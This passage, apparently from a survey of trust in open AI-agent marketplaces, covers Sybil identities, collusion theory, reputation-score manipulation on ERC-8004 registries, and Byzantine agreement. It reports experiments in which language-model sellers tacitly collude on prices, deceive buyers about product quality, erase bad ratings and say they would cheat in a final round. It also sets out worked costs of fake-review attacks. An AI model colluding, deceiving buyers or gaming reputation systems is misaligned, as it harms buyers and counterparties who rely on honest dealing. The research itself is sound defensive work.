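An identity can cost an attacker much less than it costs an honest entrant. A marketplace might require a phone number from every seller's agent. If a number costs $1 and each account costs another 5 cents to set up, a designer who assumes one number per account expects 100 accounts to cost $105. But if each number can verify five accounts, an attacker needs only 20 numbers and pays $25 in total. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) applied this reasoning to published prices for phone verification and found that per-account estimates overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The paper also cites Google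 data in which 58% of abusive accounts used numbers that supported five or more accounts.

Raising the price of a number hurts honest sellers more than attackers. At $2 a number, an honest seller with one account pays a dollar more, while the attacker pays 20 cents more per account. Maleki and colleagues recommend limiting how many accounts can share a number, with the limit low enough that sharing saves nothing. The seller with one account then pays the same as before. Limits can be loosened over time, though, which makes attacks cheaper. The anonymity network Tor raised its limit on relays per network address from two to eight, which cut the cost of one attack by between 8% and 72% in Maleki and colleagues' model, depending on the price of addresses. A strict limit also shuts out honest people who share an address.

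Attackers cannot share one proof of work among several identities, because each identity needs fresh computation. But Laurie and Clayton, whose work Maleki and colleagues describe, concluded that a proof of work hard enough to deter email spammers who control many compromised machines would also burden legitimate senders. A deposit burdens honest sellers less because they get it back, and it can also compensate a victim. However, if sellers can withdraw it quickly, an attacker can use the same money for one identity after another, just as it could reuse one laptop when a buyer tests applicants one at a time.

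Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a unique human being. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that proof-of-personhood schemes do not carry over to AI agents, which have no body to scan and which anyone can copy at almost no cost. The schemes could still certify the person behind an agent, but someone would have to decide how many agents each person may run. A limit of one would be too low for most firms, while a limit of 100 would let one person fill a marketplace. A person who passes the scan can also rent out the identity afterward, so the scheme verifies who enrolled but not who controls the agent now. Repeating the scan periodically would make identities more expensive to rent, but it would also be more trouble for everyone.

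Binding each agent to a verified person or company is the most direct defense against one owner running many agents that appear independent, since others could count owners instead of agents. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) still includes swarms of agents with individually valid identities, models swapped after registration, and owners who deny responsibility. One person can also register several companies and be counted as several owners.

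Linking agents to their owners reduces privacy. If an agent shows every counterparty the same owner's name, the counterparties can pool their records and work out the owner's suppliers, purchases and perhaps unreleased products. But if it shows each of them a different name, they can no longer tell whether two agents have the same owner. A reasonable compromise is to give each owner one fixed pseudonym per marketplace. Counterparties can then tell which agents in a marketplace share an owner, but it is harder for them to trace that owner across marketplaces. The issuer of the pseudonyms can still link them all to the owner.

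An auctioneer can guard against false names without identifying every participant. In Conitzer and Yokoo's scheme, the auctioneer asks only some bidders to prove their identity, choosing them so that a buyer who gains from bidding under two names must verify both. The buyer can verify only one, so the auctioneer removes the other and reruns the auction. Honest bidders who lose can often stay anonymous. The scheme fails if the buyer has rented a second person's identity.

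Another defense limits the damage false identities can do instead of counting identities. In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), agents extend each other a fixed amount of trust, and a payment goes through only along a chain of agents with enough unused trust between them. Each payment uses up some of that trust. Even if an attacker creates 10,000 identities that vouch for one another, honest agents cannot lose more than the trust they extended to the attacker's side of the network. This avoids the endless vouching in Douceur's argument because each agent that vouches has a limited amount of trust to give. The system disadvantages an honest translator whom nobody in the network knows yet.

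### Separate parties that act together

None of the identity checks prevents collusion, in which separate parties coordinate at the expense of others who believe they are acting independently. An issuer can confirm that two bidders have different owners, but not that they decide separately.

Yokoo and colleagues give an example of an auction that is vulnerable to collusion but not to false names. Two real bidders want goods A and B. One values them at 10 and 9, the other at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. Because the goods are substitutes, neither bidder can gain by using false names. If both bid honestly, each wins its favourite and pays 8, for a gain of 2. If they collude by each hiding its interest in the other's favourite, each still wins its favourite but pays nothing, for a gain of 10. Other sales are safe from collusion but vulnerable to false names. For example, if a seller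 picks a winner at random from everyone willing to pay a fixed price, a bidder can enter under ten names to get ten chances of winning.

Colluders don't have to communicate with each other. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues define tacit collusion in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* as the ability of sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits without an explicit agreement. The sellers' agents that match each other's price increases fit this description. The lack of an agreement matters in court because antitrust law generally requires one.

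### When a high price can last

When sellers keep prices high together, each has a short-term incentive to cheat by undercutting the others, which takes their customers until they respond. Whether cheating pays depends on how much the seller values later profit.

Let *C* be a seller's profit per period while everyone keeps the high price, *D* its profit in the one period when it undercuts them, and *N* its profit under ordinary competition, with *D* greater than *C* and *C* greater than *N*. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today. Assume that after any undercutting all sellers compete for ever. Keeping the high price is then worth

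*C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C* / (1 − δ)

Cheating brings *D* once and *N* in every later period:

*D* + δ*N* / (1 − δ)

The high price holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives *C* ≥ (1 − δ)*D* + δ*N*, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

The numerator is a seller's immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is how far its profit falls when competition follows. Every seller has to meet the condition.

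In the simulated four-seller market used in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), profit per seller is 0.08 under competition and 0.20 at the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. Collusion can therefore last if sellers value the next period's profit at no less than 0.14 / 0.26, or about 0.54, of current profit. (A smaller cut, to about 1.60, would earn slightly more and raise this threshold to 0.56.) A trader who expects to leave the market tomorrow would fall below the threshold. Software that changes its prices every hour would easily exceed it, since profit an hour from now is worth almost as much as profit now. A new name does not protect the cheat here either, because a price war lowers the price for every seller.

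A cheat may escape notice, however. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to the case where a rival detects undercutting only with probability ρ:

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + ρ(*C* − *N*))

With the same profits and a 50% chance of detection, the threshold rises to 0.70. Public price lists help buyers compare prices, but they also help colluding sellers catch those who cheat.

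Calculating sellers can sustain a high price when the condition holds, but they won't necessarily reach one. Experiments have tested whether they do.

### Experiments with pricing software

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. The programs had access only to the results of past choices and could not communicate. As Lee recounts, they learned to charge more than the competitive price, to punish a rival that undercut them, and then to return to the high price. Other researchers dispute how much of this was coordination, since programs that explore too little can get stuck at high prices by accident. The evidence from real markets is stronger. In local markets with two petrol stations in Germany, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

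Language models need far less practice to reach high prices. Fish and co-workers put GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market and told them to maximise long-run profit, and prices soon rose above the competitive level. The agents wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars, and small changes in the wording of the instruction changed how high prices went.

Keppo and colleagues tested the condition more directly, with agents built on a mid-sized open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They ran each setup ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. Two agents told to value future profit charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two told to ignore the future charged the competitive price. A patient agent paired with an impatient one settled 10% above the competitive price, and when one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices, prices were 7% above it. These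 differences are in the direction the theory predicts but smaller than it predicts, since strictly one impatient seller should be enough to end the collusion.

Lee's experiment, from October 2026, is the broadest test of different models in one market. It tested 11 combinations of the cheapest models from four companies, set to little or no reasoning, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The agents could not communicate. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, markets with four Claude agents averaged 0.79, Gemini 0.72 and DeepSeek 0.24. GPT markets averaged −0.15 because the agents let prices drift to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and so many customers left that profits collapsed.

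Mixing models didn't reliably help. Two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 0.92, higher than either model reached in markets without the other, while a market with one agent from each company averaged 0.02. With only 20 runs per combination, none of the effects of mixing remains significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. The evidence for differences between models is much stronger.

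The most puzzling result is that high prices lasted even though sellers seldom punished undercutting. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents answered a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. The agents were therefore probably not making the calculation behind the formula. They opened at a high price, lowered it for a while and then stopped. In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents took advantage by pricing a little lower, and they earned the most. Such a market looks vulnerable to any seller willing to undercut.

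How an operator connects a model to the market also affects whether it keeps prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one gets every customer. Most standard learning programs ended near the competitive price, sometimes only after millions of periods. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each period kept prices high against copies of themselves. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing every 25 periods moved towards competition. An inspector who read only the model's instructions would miss the effect of this setup.

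Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that a written ban did not reduce collusion in markets where firms choose quantities, but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion when setting prices. A buyer dealing with strangers cannot rely on such instructions, because it does not write them.

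### Does free entry protect buyers?

High prices attract new sellers, and in an open environment no one can keep them out. More sellers should make collusion harder to sustain. If *n* sellers of identical goods share a monopoly profit *M* equally, each earns *M*/*n* per period. A seller that cheats takes nearly all of *M* for one period, then earns the competitive profit of zero, so collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*n*. That is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. But an agent that changes prices hourly may have a discount factor above 0.99, so more sellers alone will not stop collusion.

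In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These figures overstate the effect of adding sellers because they all use $1.47 as the competitive price, which is correct for two sellers. The competitive price in this market falls as sellers join, and Lee calculates that it is $1.33 with four sellers under the same settings. The four sellers' price of $1.63 was 23% above that. By the same method, the figure for five sellers is about 15%, although their prices had not settled when the runs ended. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents kept profits close to the monopoly level with four sellers. More sellers probably do weaken collusion, but not for every model.

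A new seller that undercuts the others brings the price down, but one that runs a model inclined to keep prices high may charge the same high price as the others. Buyers then pay the same as before, and each seller earns a smaller share. No experiment here let sellers enter while a market was running, so the evidence comes from comparing markets that had different numbers of sellers from the start.

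False entrants add no competition. Suppose the manufacturer's agent collects quotes of $990, $960 and $940 to translate the manual and takes the lowest. If all three come from one translator who would have done the job for $500, the competition is only apparent. The translator gains nothing by undercutting itself, so it needs no patience to keep its prices up, and the condition on the discount factor doesn't apply. An entrant is a competitor only if its owner gains when it takes a sale from the others. Sellers with different owners have this incentive even if they rent the same pricing model, though they may still end up colluding.

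One honest translator who quotes $600 would spoil the scheme, as long as the buyer's agent sees the quote. To hide it, the attacker may fill the registry's first pages with its extra names. A registration fee makes that more expensive, but a fee high enough to stop it could also keep the honest translator out and make it easier for the sellers already registered to keep their price high.

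## Reputation scores and how they are manipulated

A seller with many names can use them to write reviews as well as submit quotes. Fake reviews can win the seller work because a buyer's agent may follow a fixed cutoff for reputation scores, such as "hire nobody below 90".

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* sets four conditions for relying on such a number when some reviewers are dishonest:

1. The ratings that go into the score measure the same thing on the same scale.
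2. A few dishonest reviewers cannot move the score as far as they like.
3. Each report reflects a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than it yields.

A score can meet all four conditions and still mislead if the raters can't judge the work. If a translator's past customers couldn't read Japanese, their honest praise is weak evidence that the Japanese translations are good.

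The paper applies the conditions to ERC-8004, a standard for registries of agents on blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can read and can pay to write to. The first registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. One gives each agent an identity and another collects feedback. A third, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running when the researchers gathered their data.

### The first months of ERC-8004

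The researchers collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
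| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. The paper calls the listed services "live", but its count is based only on what is listed in the agents' files, so the share of agents that would answer a request may be even lower.

The ratings fail the first condition because reviewers can enter any number and label it as they like. Some enter a score, others a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. Even ratings with the same label can use different scales. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The proposed fix is a list of permitted labels, each with a unit and a range that the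 registry enforces. Somebody would need the authority to write the list, and a new kind of service would have to wait until a label for it was added.

On every chain, at least 98.7% of reviews include neither a claimed payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers made no payments of the type x402 uses during the study. They may still have dealt with the agents they rated, by using a free service or paying another way, but a buyer cannot check whether they did.

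Manipulation is also cheap relative to the money involved. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a review. An attacker would not capture all of that, but 1% would cover the cost of a review. The small sums also suggest that there was little to steal yet.

ERC-8004 warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and it leaves scoring to outside services that choose whose reviews to count. But these services still have to use the same reviews, and the layer meant to rate reviewers did not exist in May. The registries have probably changed since then. Zhang and colleagues put the number of agent identities in blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October.

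### Tracing Sybils through their funding

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for posting a review. The researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first sent it money, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on back to a root. They flagged reviewers who shared a root because one person may have funded all of their wallets.

This method can flag innocent people. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same currency exchange may both have the exchange's wallet as their first funder, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes no step that excludes exchanges. An app that pays its new users' fees would also make them look related. The method can also miss attackers, such as one who uses a different exchange for every wallet. It ignores wallets whose first funder was a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), although the researchers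 found by other means that one operator had used a contract to fund 80 wallets on Base. Each of the 80 gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then became inactive.

The evidence of coordination is clearer for the largest groups of reviewers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all reviews on that chain. Of their scores, 73% were exactly 70. Independent customers are very unlikely to behave like this.

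Common control doesn't establish a motive, however. For Ethereum agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points, as one would expect if sellers were praising themselves. The same step raised scores by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed them on Base. Some of the flagged reviewers there may be automated services that use dozens of wallets to rate every agent they find. Such a service isn't necessarily fraudulent, but a buyer should count its reviews of an agent as one opinion.

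The paper recommends limiting the influence of each funder or verified owner instead of each wallet. But a limit per funder could make thousands of honest customers of one exchange share a single vote, and attackers who know the rule will spread their funding across several sources.

### Moving an average

Suppose a translator has *n* ratings with an average of *m* and wants to reach a threshold τ. If ratings can take any value, one more rating is enough, and its value is

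*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

An agent with 10 ratings averaging 85 needs one more rating of *v* = 990 − 850 = 140 to reach a threshold of 90. ERC-8004 accepts values up to 10³⁸, so honest reviews offer no protection, however many there are. The same formula gives the rating needed to lower an average. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a rival could have brought its average to zero with a single rating of about −155,000.

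Capping each rating at a maximum *v*ₘₐₓ stops this attack but not a slower one. The number of maximal ratings the translator then needs is

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (*v*ₘₐₓ − τ), rounded up

With a cap of 100, the same translator would need 10 × 5 / 10 = 5 reviews, which cost less than two cents in total at Base's prices. Most agents in the registries have only a few ratings, so with the same cap the median agent on each chain would need one maximal rating to reach 90.

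Using the median instead of the mean limits the effect of extreme ratings. If the ten ratings are 80, 81, 82, 84, 85, 85, 86, 88, 89 and 90, the median is 85, and it stays 85 if someone adds a rating of a million. But nine extra ratings of 100 raise it to 90, which is then the middle value of nineteen. Reaching 90 therefore takes nine fake reviews instead of the five needed with the mean, and costs about two and a half cents. An attacker who can post slightly more reviews than the honest customers combined can set the median to any permitted value. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that would cost little more than $4 at Base's prices.

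The median also discards information that buyers need. A translator who cheats one customer in five can have the same median rating as one who never cheats.

Counting only one rating per reviewer for each agent would stop a crude form of stuffing, in which a reviewer rates the same agent repeatedly (one reviewer on Base did so 1,181 times). But it would also give a long-term customer no more weight than a one-time customer, and it would not stop someone from adding ratings under new identities.

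Requiring a payment that the registry can verify would help more, since reviewers can currently enter anything in the payment field. But a seller could still buy from itself under a second name and get back everything except the marketplace's commission. At a 5% commission, $1,000 of fake sales would cost the seller $50. The requirement would also force honest customers to reveal whom they paid and prevent free services from collecting reviews. The paper also suggests a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating, which requires a judge whom both sides accept.

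### Why newcomers pay their dues

Sellers can also escape a record of complaints by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much honest dealing can survive when anyone can change names for free.

In their model, traders meet in random pairs. If both are honest, each gains 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 2 while the partner loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. In each period a fraction α of the traders leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

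When names are permanent, traders can welcome newcomers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous period, and almost everyone behaves. But if new names are free, a trader can cheat, gain a payoff of 1, and return as a newcomer. The only deterrent is to treat newcomers worse than established traders. Friedman and Resnick's solution is for established traders to cheat newcomers with some probability *q*, which the newcomers tolerate.

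How large must *q* be? A trader who cheats and changes names will still be in the market next period with probability 1 − α. If it then meets an established trader who cheats it, it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it meets a newcomer, it can no longer do the cheating itself, a loss of 1. About a fraction α of traders are newcomers, so the average loss is *q*(2(1 − α) + α), or *q*(2 − α). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

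(1 − α) × *q* × (2 − α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the traders leave each period, *q* must be at least 0.58, and the market as a whole loses about 5% of the possible gains. If a quarter leave, it loses 14%. The share lost is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of traders who leave each period. Operators who replace their agents often would therefore increase the loss.

Penalizing newcomers looks wasteful because most have done nothing wrong, but Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. For example, if everyone trusted newcomers until somebody cheated and then stopped cooperating, a single mistake or vandal would shut down the whole market.

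The disadvantages that newcomers must accept are usually milder than being cheated outright. On a site where people traded playing cards, the person without a reputation had to mail their card first. An honest new translator might offer a manufacturer a low price or agree to be paid after delivery.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor newcomer. In one example from the paper, a given fee burdens the rich a hundredth as much as the poor. Friedman and Resnick preferred giving each participant one fixed pseudonym per marketplace, in a form that its issuer cannot easily link to an owner. The issuer checks that the applicant has not had one before, then signs the new name without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. It could still guess the owner by watching which new name appears just after each request.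 The issuer must also be able to tell applicants apart, so the scheme has the same weaknesses as personhood checks.

The model assumes that the records are accurate, but reviews may be inaccurate even when they come from real customers. Friedman and Resnick mention an eBay buyer whose seller, after a mix-up, sent him a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Other users kept quiet about bad sellers for fear of a bad review in return.

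### Scores from one agent's point of view

The repairs to the average all still give each agent one public score. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score of this kind can resist Sybils. Traupman explains that symmetric scores stay the same when the participants are relabelled. They depend only on the pattern of ratings and give no name a special role.

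An attacker can duplicate the top score under any symmetric formula, meaning one that treats all names alike, such as the mean or median. Suppose 50 agents have rated one another and a translator has the highest score. The attacker creates 50 names and has them rate one another in exactly the same pattern. Nothing in the ratings distinguishes the real group from the copy, so a symmetric formula must give the translator's double the same score as the translator. Copying every review on Base would have cost about $330 at the median fee, plus the cost of registering the names.

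A score can avoid this result if it is calculated from a particular agent's position. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores that follow paths or flows of trust outward from one participant are Sybil-proof. Suppose the manufacturer's agent gives a printer it has long worked with a trust value of 8, and the printer gives one translator 6 and the attacker 2. Each agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the manufacturer, and no link can carry more than its value. The translator therefore scores 6 and the attacker 2. If the attacker adds 1,000 names that give one another 100, none of them can score higher than 2, because every route to them still runs through the printer's link to the attacker.

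However, each of the 1,000 names can still show a score of 2, so the attack succeeds if the manufacturer's agent counts their reviews as 1,000 separate opinions. To prevent this, the names have to share a total score of 2, which is how the payment limits of Zhang and colleagues work.

Such scores are less convenient than public ones because each buyer has its own, so a registry cannot publish a single ranking. Like those payment limits, the scores shut out an excellent translator who has no link to the manufacturer's contacts. A market could choose a few well-known agents as a common starting point, but then every buyer would have to trust whoever chose them. The attacker can also earn a higher value from the printer by doing good work for a while.

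### Sellers that turn dishonest

Last-mile betrayal works without false reviews or fake names. If the translator earns $20 for each of ten good leaflets and then $1,000 for a worthless manual, ten of its eleven reviews (91%) are good, but it has earned only a sixth of its income honestly. Weighting reviews by the size of the job would expose the translator afterwards, but the manufacturer would already have paid, and a seller could inflate its weighted record by making large purchases from itself. Giving recent reviews more weight limits how long a cheat can benefit from its old record, but it also makes bad reviews lose their influence sooner.

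In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where sellers could profit by lying about quality. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version five times. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality product cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, then left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A seller that passed off a low-quality product as a high-quality one made $6, compared with $4 for selling a real high-quality product, and the buyer lost $4. Sellers could also erase their ratings and start again.

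In a second version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 stake, called a warrant. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss. If buyers challenge with probability *p*, a seller who cheats under a warrant earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when *p* is above one quarter.

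With ratings alone, an average of 46 of the 357 sales in each run were low-quality products sold as high-quality ones. With warrants, this fell to 14 of 462, buyers' total gain almost doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied widely between runs, and in another set of runs without warrants, sellers listed an average of 132 low-quality products as high-quality ones.

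Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their intentions. Every seller said it would sell low quality if this were the last round and its reputation were about to disappear, and 63% said they would swap a bad record for a new name. These were hypothetical questions with two possible answers, and for the one about names, the researchers told sellers that they had many bad reviews for past fraud, whether or not they did. In practice, sellers reset their ratings in about 11% of decisions. There was also no clear pattern of sellers behaving well and then cheating. Their written reasoning turned more towards deception in the last three rounds, but low-quality production was highest in the first. There is better evidence of this pattern among human sellers. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

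A more serious limitation of the simulation is that a bad rating never lost a seller a sale, because the buyers had more money than there were goods to buy and bought everything on offer. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether reputation works when buyers act on it. The sellers were instructed to pursue only profit, so they should have cheated every time from the first round, yet most sales were honest. The effect of warrants is also partly unexplained, because a seller could have cheated without offering a warrant, still sold everything and kept the $6. Perhaps merely describing a penalty made the agents more careful.

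In further runs, the researchers posted bad financial news in a channel where sellers could talk to one another. Warrants almost eliminated cheating when the news was about higher fees or urgent debts. When the news was about a price war, sellers made 8 deceptive sales per run with warrants and 10 without, a difference too small to show that warrants helped.

A seller can also profit from a good record by selling it. Identities in ERC-8004 are transferable, so a fraudster can buy an agent that others already trust. Erasing an agent's reviews when it changes hands would prevent this, except when owners hand over their login keys in private. But an honest business would then lose its history whenever it got a new owner. Friedman and Resnick also point to work by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good name gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end. Erasing the reviews would remove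 that reason.

Stakes deter a seller from cheating even in its last deal. The stake must be larger than what the seller saves by cheating divided by the chance that a challenge succeeds. If a proper translation of the manual costs the translator $400 to produce and a worthless one costs $20, cheating saves $380. With an even chance that the manufacturer notices and can prove it, the stake has to exceed $760, which a new translator may not have. In the simulation, a challenge cost $1 and always revealed the truth, but someone has to read the Japanese manual to decide whether the translation is adequate. If the manufacturer hires several agents to do this, some may be working for the translator.

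## Reaching agreement when some agents lie

Suppose the manufacturer and the translator leave the $1,000 with a panel of agents that belong to different owners. Each member examines the manual, and the panel then either pays the translator or refunds the manufacturer. The members must all act on the same decision, because the money can go to only one party. But the translator may have bribed some of them, and the others don't know which.

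In the Byzantine agreement problem, a panel of agents must reach a shared decision, such as "pay" or "refund", even though some members may lie. A Byzantine member can do anything, including telling one member "pay" and another "refund". A solution must ensure that every honest member eventually decides and that they all make the same decision. A panel that always issued refunds would meet both requirements without examining the case, so the definition adds a third, called validity. If every honest member starts with the same verdict, the panel must adopt it.

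### Three members and one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) showed that three members cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may lie and their messages are unsigned. Suppose A announces a verdict, and B and C must act on it after telling each other what A said. B hears "pay" from A, but C reports that A said "refund". B cannot tell whether C is lying or A told them different things. Since A may be honest, B must pay whenever A says "pay", whatever C reports. By the same reasoning, C must refund whenever A says "refund". A dishonest A can therefore make the two honest members do opposite things by telling B to pay and C to refund.

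Larger groups face the same limit. If nine members could reach agreement despite three liars, then three computers, each simulating three of the nine members, could reach agreement even if one of the computers was dishonest. Three computers cannot do this, so nine members cannot withstand three liars. In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to withstand *m* liars.

Four members can reach agreement even if one of them lies. A sends its verdict to B, C and D. Each of them tells the other two what it heard from A, then follows the majority of its three reports. If D is lying, B and C each have two true reports and one false one, so both follow A's verdict. If A is lying, the other three are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. More liars require more rounds of relaying. With this method, sending one verdict to all ten members of a group takes 3,609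 messages when three of them may be lying, though later protocols need far fewer.

If members sign their messages, C can no longer misreport what A said. If A signs both "pay" and "refund", B and C can show each other the two copies and use a default they agreed on in advance, such as a refund. Lamport and colleagues proved that this works for any number of liars, provided members can tell when no more messages are coming. The method ensures only that everyone acts on the same verdict from A. If the panel has to combine its members' own verdicts, most members must still be honest.

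### One identity too many

Messages between strangers' agents can take unpredictably long to arrive, so the other agents can't tell whether a silent member is dishonest or just slow. Agreement then requires that fewer than one third of the members be dishonest, even if messages are signed.

To withstand three liars, a panel of ten agents must be able to decide with only seven votes, because the liars may never vote. Any two groups of seven members share at least four, and at least one of those four is honest. An honest member votes only once, so the panel cannot produce seven votes for "pay" and also seven for "refund".

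Now suppose the liars register one more identity, giving them four of the panel's eleven members. The panel still has to decide with only seven votes, in case all four liars stay silent. But two groups of seven may share only three members, and if all three are liars who vote both ways, the panel could reach contradictory decisions. Requiring eight votes would prevent this, but only seven members are honest, so the liars could block every decision by not voting. The panel would need thirteen members to withstand four liars.

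The owner of a closed system can make sure that the panel has thirteen agents, but in an open environment, where new identities are easy to create, the liars can add another identity of their own each time an honest agent joins.

The number of liars can also grow without new registrations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes a fixed, known number of Byzantine members, but hostile instructions can spread between agents. If all ten members run the same model, a text that fools one of them may also fool the others.

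### Counting money or computing power instead of members

*Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) proves that when parties can create identities freely, no protocol can guarantee agreement, however small the share of dishonest parties. This holds even if every message arrives on time and everyone knows how many parties there are.

Suppose that, of 100 parties, 99 are honest and say "refund", while one liar invents 99 members who say "pay". By validity, the honest members must refund. Now keep the same 198 identities and messages but change who is behind them, so that one honest member says "refund", 98 honest members say "pay", and the liar runs the other 99 identities. The honest member who says "refund" sees what it saw before, so it must refund, and the other 98 must do the same to agree with it. But the 98 cannot rule out that this member is a liar too. In that case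 every honest member said "pay", so by validity the 98 must pay, and no protocol can make them both refund and pay.

Permissionless protocols therefore base influence on a scarce resource instead of counting members. In Bitcoin, that resource is computing power (proof of work), and in many newer blockchains it is currency that members have deposited (proof of stake). A member that splits into 1,000 identities also splits its deposit, so it gains no votes. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden worked out how large a share of the resource liars can hold before agreement becomes impossible. That limit depends on message delays and on what information the protocol has about who is taking part.

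| What the protocol knows | Example | Messages arrive within a known time | Delays are unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bitcoin | Less than half, with high probability | Impossible even without liars |
| A list of identities, some of which may be absent | Ouroboros | Less than half, with high probability | Impossible even without liars |
| A list of identities whose honest owners are all present | Algorand | Less than half, with certainty | Less than a third |

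Bitcoin cannot guarantee that participants will reach agreement. A protocol that has no information about who is taking part and makes no random choices may run forever without reaching a decision, even if the liars hold a tiny share of the resource and only delay messages.

The impossible cases arise because agents can't tell whether a silent identity has left or its messages are late. When half of the identities fall silent, the rest should carry on without them if they have left for good. But if their messages are only late, both halves may carry on separately and reach different decisions.

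A panel of agents could weight votes by deposits, as long as its honest members stay online. The richest member would then have the most votes, and a translator who expects many disputes might find it worthwhile to deposit a third of the total. Former members are also a danger because they lose nothing by selling their old keys once they have withdrawn their deposits. Someone who buys enough of these keys can write a false history of the panel's decisions, and an agent that has been offline for months might accept it unless the protocol has safeguards such as keys that expire.

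### A common answer can be wrong

Lamport and colleagues noted that their protocol ensures only that all the computers use the same radar reading, which may be meaningless if the radar is faulty. Similarly, if every honest member of the panel relies on the same faulty glossary and approves a bad translation, validity requires the panel to approve it too.

Even a panel within the one-third limit can be less accurate than one honest checker. Suppose each honest member judges a translation correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, and liars always vote for the wrong verdict. A majority vote of three honest members is right 90% of the time. A panel of seven with two liars will still reach agreement, but its majority is right only 74% of the time, because at least four of the five honest members have to be right.

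A flaw in the voting rules can make this worse. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found one in their own protocol, which issues a signed certificate for each verdict. Five of eight honest agents voted that the evidence for a claim was "insufficient", and three voted "support". Two dishonest agents also voted "support", which produced a tie, and the published tie-break rule made "support" the verdict. The three honest supporters and the two liars were enough to sign a valid certificate for a verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Xu and colleagues fixed the flaw by requiring a lead of at least one vote, which reduced the share of rounds that ended in a decision by at most two percentage points.

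### Language models as members

The classical guarantees assume that honest members follow the protocol exactly. Experiments have tested language models that receive only a description of the task and have to work out how to agree.

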